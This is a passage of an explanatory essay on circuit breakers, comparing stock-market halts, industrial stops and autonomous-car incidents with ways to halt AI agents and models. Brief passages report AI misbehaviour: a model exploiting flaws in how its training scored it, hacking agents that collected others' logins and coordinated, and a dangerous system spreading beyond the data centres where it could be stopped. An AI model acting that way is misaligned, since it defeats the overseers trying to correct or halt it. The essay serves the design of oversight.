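| January 1997 | 350 or 550 points (about 5.4 or 8.5 per cent) | 30 or 60 minutes | The Dow had roughly tripled |
| April 1998 | 10, 20 or 30 per cent | One hour, two hours or the rest of the day; shorter in the afternoon | The halts of October 1997 |
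| 2012 | S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent | 15 minutes, 15 minutes or the rest of the day | The flash crash of May 2010 |

The breaker first tripped at 2:36 p.m. on 27 October 1997, when the Dow was down 350 points, or only 4.5 per cent. Trading resumed at 3:06, the index lost another 200 points, and at 3:30 the market closed for the day. SEC staff found that the Dow had fallen at least 4.5 per cent on 11 earlier days since 1945, and saw little sign that buyers had been running out. This was probably a false stop. The exchanges had set the trip point as a number of points rather than a percentage, and the index had kept growing. In 1988, a fall of 350 points would have been about 17 per cent. A £10,000 limit on an AI agent that handles invoices would become too low in the same way if the company tripled in size and nobody raised it.

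The 1998 levels, by contrast, were too hard to trigger. In May 2010 the Dow dropped about 9 per cent within minutes, just short of the first level. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have halted trading, because that level did not apply after 2:30 p.m. and the crash came at about 2:45.

The working group says that the industry's choice of 7 per cent was in effect a compromise, and that nobody can set these levels precisely. There were, however, records to check them against. From 1962 to early 2021 the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent below the previous close on only 16 days, or about once every four years, so a halt at that level will not become routine. No AI company has a record that long of how its signals behave on ordinary days.

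### Five seconds in May 2010

The CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the report by the American futures and stock market regulators, begins its account of the crash with a mutual fund company's program to sell $4.1 billion of E-mini futures, which follow the S&P 500. The company started the program at 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous. It sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then resold them, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

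The price fell 3 per cent between 2:41 and 2:45. By then the high-frequency traders were mostly trading with one another, and in 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Outstanding buy orders had shrunk to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent in those few seconds.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Many traders leave *stop-loss orders*, instructions to sell automatically if the price drops to a certain level, and the software pauses trading when carrying out those orders would push the price down too far at once. The pause was therefore preventive, triggered by a fall that was about to happen. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 and the price steadied. According to CME Group, it rose 40 points, nearly 4 per cent, over the next three minutes.

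The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices rose. The pause had stopped the fall even though the selling that caused it continued, apparently because buyers needed a moment to arrive. One recovery cannot prove this, since prices had fallen so far in a few minutes that buyers would have come sooner or later. But prices began to recover within seconds of the pause, and the CFTC and SEC concluded that a pause can give traders time to reconsider and algorithms time to reset.

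Individual shares did much worse. Trading firms had their own automatic stops, which shut off their systems when prices moved too far. Each stop made sense for the firm that owned it, but together they removed many of the buyers while the sellers carried on. Some firms stayed out because they feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60 per cent away from their earlier prices, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled those trades that evening. The SEC then introduced pauses that stop trading in a share everywhere at once, and the bands later replaced them.

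In trading halts, the scope of a stop matters as much as its trip point. A halt that removes only the cautious participants can make things worse for those who remain. Companies could create the same problem with AI agents if their fraud-checking agents shut down during a surge of odd traffic while their payment agents kept running.

### August 2015, when the signal was out of date

On Monday 24 August 2015, after a sell-off in Asia, American shares fell steeply at the opening. By 9:35 the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 was 7.8 per cent below Friday's close, but the market-wide circuit breaker did not trip because the index's reported fall never exceeded 5.2 per cent.

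SEC staff explained why in a research note (Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints its opening pages). The index took each company's price only from the exchange that listed it. The New York Stock Exchange opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened trading in 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies. For the others, the index was still using Friday's prices.

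It is hard to say whether this missed halt did any harm. By 9:40 the fund had risen back above its opening price, before a 15-minute halt would have ended. A halt would have protected people who sold at the bottom but delayed everyone else. The index's publisher later switched to prices from all exchanges, and the MWCB Working Group thinks this probably helped the circuit breaker act on accurate figures in 2020.

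The single-security stops tripped 1,278 times that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of them funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. About four-fifths of all exchange-traded products had no pause, while others paused repeatedly. One fund of low-volatility shares reopened at 9:36, paused after 15 seconds, reopened at 9:42 and paused again 15 seconds later. According to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), 50 of the 462 funds it covers paused more than four times, and one paused 11 times.

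On August 24th, 2015, many of the shares held by exchange-traded funds had not started trading, so the funds were hard to value, and after a five-minute pause traders often knew little more than before. The reopening auction could also set a price only within narrow limits around the last one, so a fund whose last price was badly wrong might need several pauses to return to a sensible level. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, trace the pauses to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of firms willing to take the other side. The fund industry's trade body, ICI, blames the trading rules. Gerig and Murphy's explanation probably accounts for most of the first pauses and ICI's for many of the repeats. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* describes the exchange's remedy, which was to widen the limits on reopening prices and extend a halt automatically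 when no acceptable price emerges.

A five-second pause was enough in 2010 because the market lacked buyers, and they could arrive in that time. In 2015, five minutes was too short because prices for the underlying shares took longer to become available. The right length for a pause depends on what people are waiting for. When nobody can predict how long that will take, it is safer to reset once it arrives than after a fixed time.

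### China's two levels and the magnet effect

China's stock exchanges introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A move of 5 per cent in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, paused trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5 per cent, and about seven minutes after trading resumed, its loss reached 7 per cent. On 7 January the index hit both limits again, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the rule that day.

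Many people blamed the *magnet effect*, in which traders hurry to sell as the price nears a trip point, and so push the price into it. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) explains why this could happen. Someone with a lot of shares to sell would normally spread the sales over time, because a large sale lowers the price the seller gets, but a possible halt makes spreading them out risky.

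Suppose a fund has to sell a block of shares today. Selling it all at once would cost £10,000 in worse prices, while selling it in two halves an hour apart would cost £2,500 per half. If a halt prevents the second sale, holding the unsold half overnight costs the fund £25,000 in risk. If the chance of a halt is *q*, the expected cost of waiting is £5,000 + (£22,500 × *q*), so the fund should sell everything immediately if *q* is above about 22 per cent. But that sale lowers the price and raises *q* for every other seller, some of whom will then cross their own threshold and sell immediately too.

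Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing reach a similar result by different reasoning in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy more shares, and keep the debt safe by constantly adjusting their holdings. They can't adjust during a halt, and a fall in prices during it could wipe them out. So they have to sell as the trip point approaches, and the pessimists will buy only at a lower price. The breaker narrows the day's price range, but it makes prices more volatile and, when the trip point is near, more likely to reach it.

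In that model a halt lasts until the end of the day. Sellers have much less to fear from a 15-minute halt, so the effect should be strongest when the next level is near and closes the market for the day. China's second level did this and was only two percentage points below the first, so the theory would predict a particularly strong effect. The American halts of 1997 had the same flaw. According to the MWCB Working Group, the consensus afterwards was that selling between the two levels may have increased because they were close together and traders knew the second would end trading for the day. The current American levels are six and seven percentage points apart, and only the last closes the market for the day.

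China's experience is weaker evidence than it looks. A fast-falling market can pass 5 per cent and then 7 per cent without a breaker, and no one can rerun 4 January to see what would have happened without one. In 2016, advisers to the SEC still thought the evidence strong enough to suggest raising the first American trip point from 7 to 10 per cent. The exchanges kept it at 7, and the market reached that level four years later.

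### Four halts in March 2020

The circuit breaker tripped on four days within two weeks as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The times and figures come from the working group, and each fall is measured from the previous close.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 | −8.0 per cent | −7.6 per cent |
| 12 | 9:35:44 | −9.6 per cent | −9.5 per cent |
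| 16 | 9:30:01 | −12.2 per cent | −12 per cent |
| 18 | 12:56:17 | −9.8 per cent | −5.2 per cent |

More than 9,000 securities stopped on time on each day, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt ending. The working group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening, before most S&P 500 stocks had traded, but the group still decided against starting the breaker later in the morning.

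The index fell further after every halt. That doesn't make the halts failures, since they were meant to buy time, but the evidence that they calmed the market is mostly that second-to-second price swings shrank soon after each reopening. Prices usually swing most in the first minutes of the day, however, and three of the halts came then, so the swings would have shrunk somewhat anyway. The group was also judging rules its own members had written.

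Outside evidence on the minutes after a halt is mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after reopening, but that people bought more of the shares that had been hit hardest. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the exchanges' trade body, the World Federation of Exchanges, announces a more favourable study in which trading became cheaper and selling pressure eased. *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) finds that pauses in single shares on the Nasdaq exchange broke price trends and helped the market find a price, but raised volatility.

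March 2020 mostly counts against the magnet effect. The federation's study found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts, according to the abstract in John Lothian News. On 11 March the index fell 6.07 per cent, less than a percentage point short of the trip point, and then recovered. After the four halts it never reached the second level at 13 per cent. The working group treats this as evidence that there is no magnet effect at either level, which goes too far, because on three of the four days the index never came within three points of 13 per cent. The group drew no conclusion about the 20 per cent level, where theory predicts the strongest effect, because the index has not been near it since the rule began.

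The halts also exposed a problem with overlapping stops. Futures had an overnight limit of 5 per cent, and they hit it before the opening on three of the four days, so nobody could tell from the futures price whether shares were about to open 6 per cent down or 10. The futures exchange has since moved its limit to 7 per cent and now reopens futures five minutes before shares, so that a futures price is available when the share auctions begin. At each halt, the exchange's staff heard the news on a conference call and then stopped futures trading by hand, which took about a minute.

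Even with prices recorded every second, nobody can say which of the four halts was needed. The records can show how often a trip point would have triggered a halt and what happened next, but not what would have happened on 18 March if trading had continued.

### Where AI differs from a market

Setting a trip point for an AI system is harder than setting one for a stock exchange. Share prices are public, everyone agrees on what they mean, and the S&P 500 updates every second. The nearest equivalents for an AI agent are indirect signs of harm, such as payments to new accounts or network scans, and whoever chooses one is guessing which harm it indicates. Even the exchanges had a faulty signal in 2015, though they could discover the error the same day by comparing the index with the fund.

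Markets can also recover during a pause, since a lower price attracts buyers. But a hacking agent that is paused for 15 minutes will carry on from where it was when someone switches it back on, much as OpenAI's hacking agents did in July 2026 after a two-day stop. A timed pause helps when events are moving too fast, such as when two pricing programs keep undercutting each other. It does little about a system that is pursuing the wrong aim or a person who is misusing one.

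Trading can resume after a halt with little permanent loss, and exchanges can cancel the worst trades because they know who bought and who sold. Neither a halt nor a cancellation can undo the theft of data or the publication of model weights.

Exchanges also publish their trip points. The industry valued this certainty after the March halts, and honest traders need it to plan. But a thief who knows that an invoice agent stops at £10,000 an hour will take £9,000. Publishing the level may also cause a rush, since an agent told to finish a job before its budget closes has the same reason to hurry as a fund with shares to sell before a halt. This extends Subrahmanyam's reasoning and may not hold for agents, but it would be easy to test.

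A market-wide halt stops trading on every American exchange because they all follow the same rule. AI providers have no common rule, so a halt at one provider resembles the private stops of May 2010 more than a market-wide halt.

### Circuit breakers for markets of AI agents

The comparison works best where AI agents form an actual market. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, that human-level general intelligence might appear first in a network of agents that hire and pay one another, rather than in a single model. They propose putting such networks in a controlled marketplace that connects to the open internet and the real financial system only through monitored channels. They suggest many safeguards for it, including circuit breakers.

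The signals would include volatility, a jump in the rate of transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, and the speed at which the network creates new tools. The marketplace would respond in tiers. At the mild end, it would raise the cost of transactions or limit the request rate for particular fast-moving agents or for one part of the market. At the other end, it would pause all non-essential activity. Separate emergency controls would let the marketplace switch off dangerous functions, such as tools that let an agent modify itself.

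After a halt, the anomaly would be sent for analysis, and the marketplace would resume full operation only once the anomaly had been classified and, if necessary, contained. For the reasons already given, this is a better reset for AI than an exchange's 15-minute clock, though it could take far longer. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that stopping one agent is not enough if it has handed parts of its work to others, so the marketplace has to keep track of every delegated task. They would hide the monitoring details from the agents, whereas exchanges disclose theirs.

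The local tiers carry the risk that appeared in August 2015. If some agents sell weather data and others use it to price crop insurance, a breaker that pauses the data sellers may leave the insurers quoting prices from that morning's forecast, like an index calculated from Friday's prices. A marketplace that pauses one group would have to warn or pause those that depend on it, which requires knowing who they are. Rising transaction costs could also create a small magnet effect if agents see them coming and rush to trade first.

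The proposal gives no figures for its trip points and leaves testing market designs to later work. Some evidence comes from simulated financial markets, whose artificial traders follow fixed rules and are much simpler than agents built on language models. *Market Stability vs. Market Resilience* (2019), by Sandrine Jacob Leal and Mauro Napoletano, compares several remedies in a simulated market that produces flash crashes by itself. A circuit breaker that acted before an extreme price move took effect eliminated the crashes and markedly reduced volatility. One that acted after the move left volatility unchanged and made the crashes last longer. A tax on transactions, which Tomašev and colleagues also suggest for agents, made crashes rarer but slowed recovery from those that still happened.

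## Choosing what the stop does

Stopping a system carries risks, so a designer has to decide what the stop will do as well as when it will act. A stock market can halt for 15 minutes with little harm because owners can sell their shares later, but few other systems can be stopped so safely. A car that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than one that keeps moving, and a company that cuts off an AI service may also cut off a hospital that relies on it.

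### Three ways to stop a machine

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, divides stops into three categories. A *category 0* stop cuts the power at once and lets the machine coast to a stop. A *category 1* stop brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. A *category 2* stop also brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on, so the machine can hold its position and restart quickly.

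Braking a machine with its motor can make it safe faster than cutting the power. A large circular saw can spin for a minute after its power is cut, but a motor that brakes the blade may stop it in seconds. A controlled stop needs working controls, though, and if those have failed, the only option is to cut the power. The standard does not accept category 2, which leaves the power on after the stop, for emergency stops, because a machine that still has power can move unexpectedly.

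Sudden stops can hurt people too. Perez explains that escalators use a "glide stop" for routine halts, which brings the steps to rest over as much as 60 inches (1.5 metres). The emergency button stops the steps at once and can throw riders down. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons because it feared pranksters would injure people by pressing them. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

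AI agents can stop in similar ways. A category 0 stop ends the agent's program immediately, even partway through a step. A category 1 stop lets the agent finish or undo its current step and save a record, then removes its access. A category 2 stop pauses the agent but leaves its memory and logins intact. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a category 2 stop that holds an agent just before a particular action until a condition is met or an optional time limit runs out. Resuming when time runs out is reasonable for a brief recheck, but it is a bad default for a large payment that nobody has approved.

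### Shutting down a chemical plant

Suppose a reactor mixes two chemicals that give off heat as they react, and a pump circulates water to cool it. If an operator cuts all the power, the pump stops but the chemicals already inside keep reacting. The temperature rises, the reaction speeds up, and the vessel may burst. The safe order is to close the valve that feeds in more chemicals, keep the pump running until the reaction dies down, and only then switch off the pump.

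Perez calls this a *sequenced shutdown*. Engineers work out the sequence in advance, and trained operators and automatic systems follow it. American workplace safety law allows for this even when a court halts an operation because of imminent danger. The court's order can't exclude the people needed to stop the plant "in a safe and orderly manner".

Power can also fail by accident, so engineers decide in advance what each part will do when it does. One spring can shut the feed valve while another opens a valve to an emergency supply of cooling water. An AI agent needs similar defaults. If anything fails, its payments should be blocked, but the record of past payments and the means of cancelling them should stay available. A single switch that also turned off the record and the means of cancelling would make it harder to limit the damage.

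### The Cruise car that moved again

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

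The car pulled over as a safety response. Exponent, an engineering consultancy Cruise hired to find the cause, concluded that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was programmed to move the car out of traffic. One of the car's cameras had the pedestrian's legs in view, but the software did not classify them as part of a person. Exponent also judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

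California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay put after a collision like this one. A car that stays put may block a lane for a while, but that does much less harm than dragging a trapped person. If a blocked lane costs £500 and dragging someone does £5 million of harm, the car should stay put whenever the chance that someone is trapped exceeds about one in 10,000.

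### The Waymo cars that stood still

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and sometimes they also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, then wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the checks as a precaution when its service was smaller.

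According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator, some lights were out by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Requests for help rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, a total that Waymo notes includes stops caused by ordinary traffic. In over 96 per cent of these stops the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to go and move the car.

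The remaining stops did serious harm. According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, at least 63 cars needed manual retrieval. At least three obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. SFCTA also says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is probably the number of stops, not cars. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it has for each car.

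A backlog like this can build quickly. If remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive, 150 cars will be waiting after half an hour, and the next one to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. Stopping to ask for help is sensible for each car, but all the cars depend on the same few people, and the stopped cars make the traffic worse. According to an essay from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so clearing them might have required moving particular cars first. Like the reactor, the fleet had to be shut down in a particular order. Waymo says that when it suspended the service, it told cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

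The company has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. The alert gives the whole fleet a trip point, which no single car could provide. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, who directs a research centre at George Mason University, sees the outage as a reason to regulate how operators use remote help.

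Regulators have so far taken a narrower view. When Waymo applied to expand, San Diego's transit agency objected that stopped cars could block its buses and trolley tracks. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff ruled this objection out of scope, partly because another state agency judges whether the cars are safe on the road. Staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders in a major disruption, then approved the expansion in August.

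The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, but Waymo's cars should have moved out of the way, so a designer who had learned only from the Cruise case would have made the Waymo case worse. A rule such as "stop where you are" or "pull over" is safe only in the conditions its designer had in mind, and the system has to recognise those conditions after something has gone wrong.

### Responses from mild to severe

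In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams set out what a developer can do about a dangerous model that is already in use. They wanted a range of options because a company that can only shut everything down will hesitate to act. The developer can limit who uses the model, how often they use it, what it can do and what it is used for, or shut it down. The table lists six of these responses, from mild to severe.

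| Response | What it stops | What it leaves running | Who is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the service | Harm that needs volume, such as mass phishing | All kinds of misuse, at a lower rate | Heavy users, and agents that run out of time halfway through a task |
| Block an account | Misuse through that account | The same person's other accounts | The account holder and, if the block is a mistake, that holder's customers |
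| Block a capability, such as web browsing | Harm that depends on it | Everything else, including tasks it has already started elsewhere | Honest users of that capability |
| Fall back to an earlier model | Harm that only the newer model can do | Anything the earlier model can also do | Users who need the newer model, or whose software relies on its behaviour |
| Suspend the model | All new use through the company | Agents that switch to another company's model, and copies outside the company's control | Every customer, and the people those customers serve |
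| Shut down the machines, or delete the model | Everything running on those machines | Copies elsewhere, and messages already sent | All of the above, anyone sharing the machines, and investigators if records are lost |

Companies have since put several of these into regular use. Fable 5 falls back to a weaker model for risky requests, and Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to approved organisations. Companies also use similar responses on models still in development. According to Perez, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had rolled back part of a model's training in February, after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in how the training scored it. In April it had also frozen some of its training environments.

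Developers can still find it hard to limit a response to particular users. The US order of June 2026 covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. O'Brien, Ee and Williams had warned that identifying groups of users might require identity checks, particularly for customers who reach a model through another company's application. Such checks reduce people's privacy even if no emergency ever comes.

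#### How severe the response should be

A more severe response is worthwhile if the extra harm it prevents exceeds the extra harm it does. Suppose misuse of a model causes £500,000 of harm a day. Blocking the accounts responsible would stop 80 per cent of it and cost honest users £5,000. Suspending the model would stop all of it and cost customers £300,000. Suspension would prevent another £100,000 of harm but cost another £295,000, so the company should block the accounts. If the misuse caused £5 million of harm a day, suspension would prevent another £1 million and be the better choice.

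But starting with a mild response and escalating takes time. If the company needs an hour to tell whether each response has worked, and harm doubles every 20 minutes, harm will be 64 times greater after two failed attempts. When harm grows that fast, it is better to suspend the model first and restore access in stages.

Milder responses can also fail because attackers adapt. In one scenario in *Deployment Corrections*, criminals use a leaked model to break through the safeguards on another company's model. The company considers limiting access to approved customers, but the leaked model is good enough at hacking to take over their accounts, so the company withdraws its own model completely.

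#### The cost to services that depend on the model

Early shutdowns did little damage because few people depended on the systems. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien, Ee and Williams expected later shutdowns to be harder. A shutdown can break customers' applications, push customers to less careful competitors and, in some industries, cause deaths.

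California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government use graded measures as well as a full shutdown.

Customers can reduce the damage by arranging a fallback beforehand, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. *Deployment Corrections* recommends writing these plans into contracts, at least where an interruption could be dangerous. If a thousand firms choose the same rival model as their backup, they will all turn to it at once and may face the same kind of queue as Waymo's cars. Human staff can take over only if there are enough of them and they still know how to do the work.

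Some tasks have no adequate fallback. O'Brien, Ee and Williams suggest that in such cases it may be safer to limit the AI's role from the start, and give the decision to launch a nuclear weapon as an example.

### Where a stop can act

People also have to choose where to apply a stop. An agent depends on a model, a program that runs it, logins, a network connection, a data centre and chips. Different organisations usually control these. The table shows what a stop at each place leaves behind.

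| Place | What a stop there does | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider stops it from answering | Instructions it has already issued, and the program, which can call another model |
| Agent program | The company that runs the agent ends the program | Copies of the program elsewhere, and jobs it has scheduled |
| Credentials | The company cancels the agent's logins | Any other logins the agent has collected or created |
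| Network | The company cuts the agent's connection | Whatever the agent can do inside the cut-off area, and tasks already under way outside it |
| Data centre | The operator stops the servers or cuts the power | Copies in other places, though the records of what happened may be lost |
| Chip | A built-in lock stops the chip from working without a valid licence | Every chip made without the lock |

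Perez lists a similar set of places to act and found no law, standard or company policy that provides for a halt at several of them at once. The July attack on Hugging Face shows why such a halt would be useful. The agents had collected other people's logins, so cancelling their own would not have locked them out. They also coordinated through a store of shared software components, which Perez counts as another place to act. Removing that channel would have disrupted the group, but each agent could have continued alone.

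#### Limiting an agent beforehand

After several such incidents, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice calls for the ability to halt an agent immediately, but much of it concerns limits that make a halt easier. SC Magazine UK reports that each agent should have its own identity and short-lived credentials, and that the network should allow only approved connections. DIGIT reports that the agency prefers a disconnected environment for the riskiest work, with tools and information downloaded in advance.

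Short-lived credentials cut off an agent by default unless they are renewed. If a login lasts 15 minutes and a separate service has to renew it, someone can halt the agent by telling that service not to renew. The agent loses access within 15 minutes even if nobody can find the machine it is running on. However, if the renewal service breaks, every agent that relies on it stops too. Fifteen minutes would also be too slow for a fault like Knight Capital's, so a company would still need a way to cancel a login immediately.

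Giving each agent its own identity lets a company stop one agent without stopping the others. If 50 agents share one login and one misbehaves, cancelling the login halts all 50, so the company may hesitate to do it.

#### Data centres and chips

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate how ready various methods are for use. They see no technological obstacle to restricting AI at the data-centre level, but they give controls built into chips their lowest rating, which means that even working prototypes are lacking. Perez describes proposals for chips that would need a periodically renewed licence key, but no law in force covers this. Export controls restrict who can buy advanced chips but don't affect what a chip does once installed.

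Barnett and colleagues think a dangerous system would be fairly simple to shut down if it were running only in known data centres. If it had spread to personal computers, they are not sure that anyone could stop it. They suggest researching measures such as switching off parts of the electricity grid, weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and aggressive cyberattacks. Any of these could kill people by cutting off hospitals or water supplies, so they would be justified only against a catastrophe. Barnett and colleagues also recommend making it harder for such a system to spread, for example by having cloud companies verify their customers' identities.

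Published model weights remain available after a stop at any of the first five places in the table. Chip locks might stop some downloaded copies if someone built the locks and the copies ran on the new chips. Downloadable models trail the best closed ones by roughly three to twelve months on common benchmarks, so suspending a closed model because of its capabilities may delay access to those capabilities for only a limited time.

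When nobody can stop an AI system, the remaining option is to protect what it might attack. Barnett and colleagues propose circuit breakers for stock markets, power grids, supply chains and similar systems, so that a failure in one part does not spread to the rest.

### Half a batch of payments

The invoice agent shows how these choices fit together. Suppose it is working through a batch of 200 invoices averaging £600 each, and an alarm goes off at three o'clock, when it has sent payment for half of them. The bank pays some suppliers immediately and holds other payments until five.

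| Payments | Value | Position at three o'clock | Effect of ending the agent's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | £36,000 | The money has gone | None |
| 39 | £23,400 | The bank will send the money at five | None, so the money still goes |
| 1 | £600 | The agent has sent the order but not recorded the bank's reply | The company does not know whether it has paid |
| 100 | £60,000 | Waiting in the agent's queue | The company keeps the money for now |

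Pulling the plug on the agent protects only the last 100 payments. A better stop has an order, like the reactor's.

1. The program between the agent and the bank blocks all new payments. This takes seconds and does not need the agent's cooperation.
2. The finance manager asks the bank to cancel the 39 held payments, using a login that the agent does not have. If the company had only the agent's login, cancelling it first would lock the manager out.
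3. The manager looks up the uncertain payment in the bank's records and marks it as paid or unpaid.
4. Someone saves the agent's records, then cancels its logins and ends the program. If it has handed invoices to other agents, they have to stop too.

The manager should cancel all 39 held payments without first working out which are forged. If one in ten is forged, about £2,340 is at risk, while paying the other 35 suppliers late might cost £20 each, or £700 in total. The company can pay any supplier who needs the money urgently by hand, if someone has kept a list of who is waiting.

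The order would change if a fraudster had taken control of the agent. Letting it finish a step or tidy its records would then give the fraudster more time, so staff should cancel its logins at the same moment as the block and collect the records from outside the agent. When the cause is unknown, it is safer to assume the agent is compromised.

Some steps also need to happen together. If the agent pays for goods and then tells the warehouse to expect them, a stop between the two leaves the company with a delivery that nobody is ready to receive. The agent's designer can reduce this problem by choosing safe points to pause, such as after each completed order. The designer can also give each payment a unique reference, so that the bank can refuse the payment if the agent sends it again with the same reference.

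No stop can recall the 60 payments already sent, but the company could have reduced that number. If the agent paid invoices in groups of 20 and waited for a check after each group, at most £12,000 would leave before someone could notice a problem. The checks would slightly delay payments to honest suppliers, even on days when nothing was wrong.

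## Making the stop reliable: methods from industrial safety

Every step in stopping the invoice agent depends on something working. The program between the agent and the bank may have crashed, or the finance manager's login may have expired. An emergency stop can go unused for years, so people may not notice such a fault until they need the stop. Engineers who build stops for chemical plants and oil platforms face the same problem, and they have methods for keeping a stop in working order and estimating how often it will fail.

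### Sensor, logic and valve

A control system might adjust the flow of gas into a tank to keep the pressure steady. A *safety instrumented system* is a separate system that shuts off the gas only if the pressure reaches a set limit, called the trip point. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes its three parts. Sensors measure the pressure, a *logic solver* (usually a small computer) compares the reading with the trip point, and a valve closes if the reading has reached it.

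The safety system has its own sensor, computer and valve because a fault in the control system may cause the pressure to rise. If both systems relied on one gauge and it stuck at a normal reading, the control system would keep adding gas and the safety system would never trip.

Oil platforms have one safety system that stops individual pieces of equipment, another that shuts down the whole platform, and a third that detects fire and gas. If one computer ran them all, a single failure could disable all three. Norwegian rules also require a way to shut the platform down from the control room without relying on any programmable part. Full separation is sometimes impractical, so two systems may share a valve, but each has its own device for closing it. The emergency system can then close the valve even if the other system's device fails. The invoice agent's automatic limit and the finance manager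 could share the bank's payment block in the same way, as long as each has a separate login.

The valve is also *fail-safe*. Like the chemical reactor's spring-loaded feed valve, it closes if the power fails or someone cuts the cable. A sensor that detects its own fault can send a reading outside the valid range, which marks the measurement as unreliable. The drawback is more false stops, because every power cut now shuts the plant. Fail-safe design doesn't suit a system that must keep running to be safe, such as a nuclear reactor's cooling pumps, which need backup power.

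### How often a stop may fail

The international standard IEC 61508 and its process-industry version, IEC 61511, grade stops by *safety integrity level*. For a stop that people expect to need no more than once a year, the level depends on the chance that it fails when needed.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
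| 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose that without a stop a tank would burst once in ten years, and the company will accept a burst once in 5,000 years. The stop can then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, so it has to meet safety integrity level 2.

For a stop that acts more often than once a year, the standard measures reliability in dangerous failures per hour instead. A filter that screens every message to a chatbot belongs in this group, because a dangerous request may arrive soon after the filter breaks.

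A higher level is not always safer. Lundteigen warns that a level 4 system is complex, hard to maintain and more likely to halt production. Process plants usually combine several independent stops at level 1 or 2. If two independent stops each fail one time in 50, both will fail together one time in 2,500. Railway signalling has to meet level 4 because it has no backup when it shows a green light.

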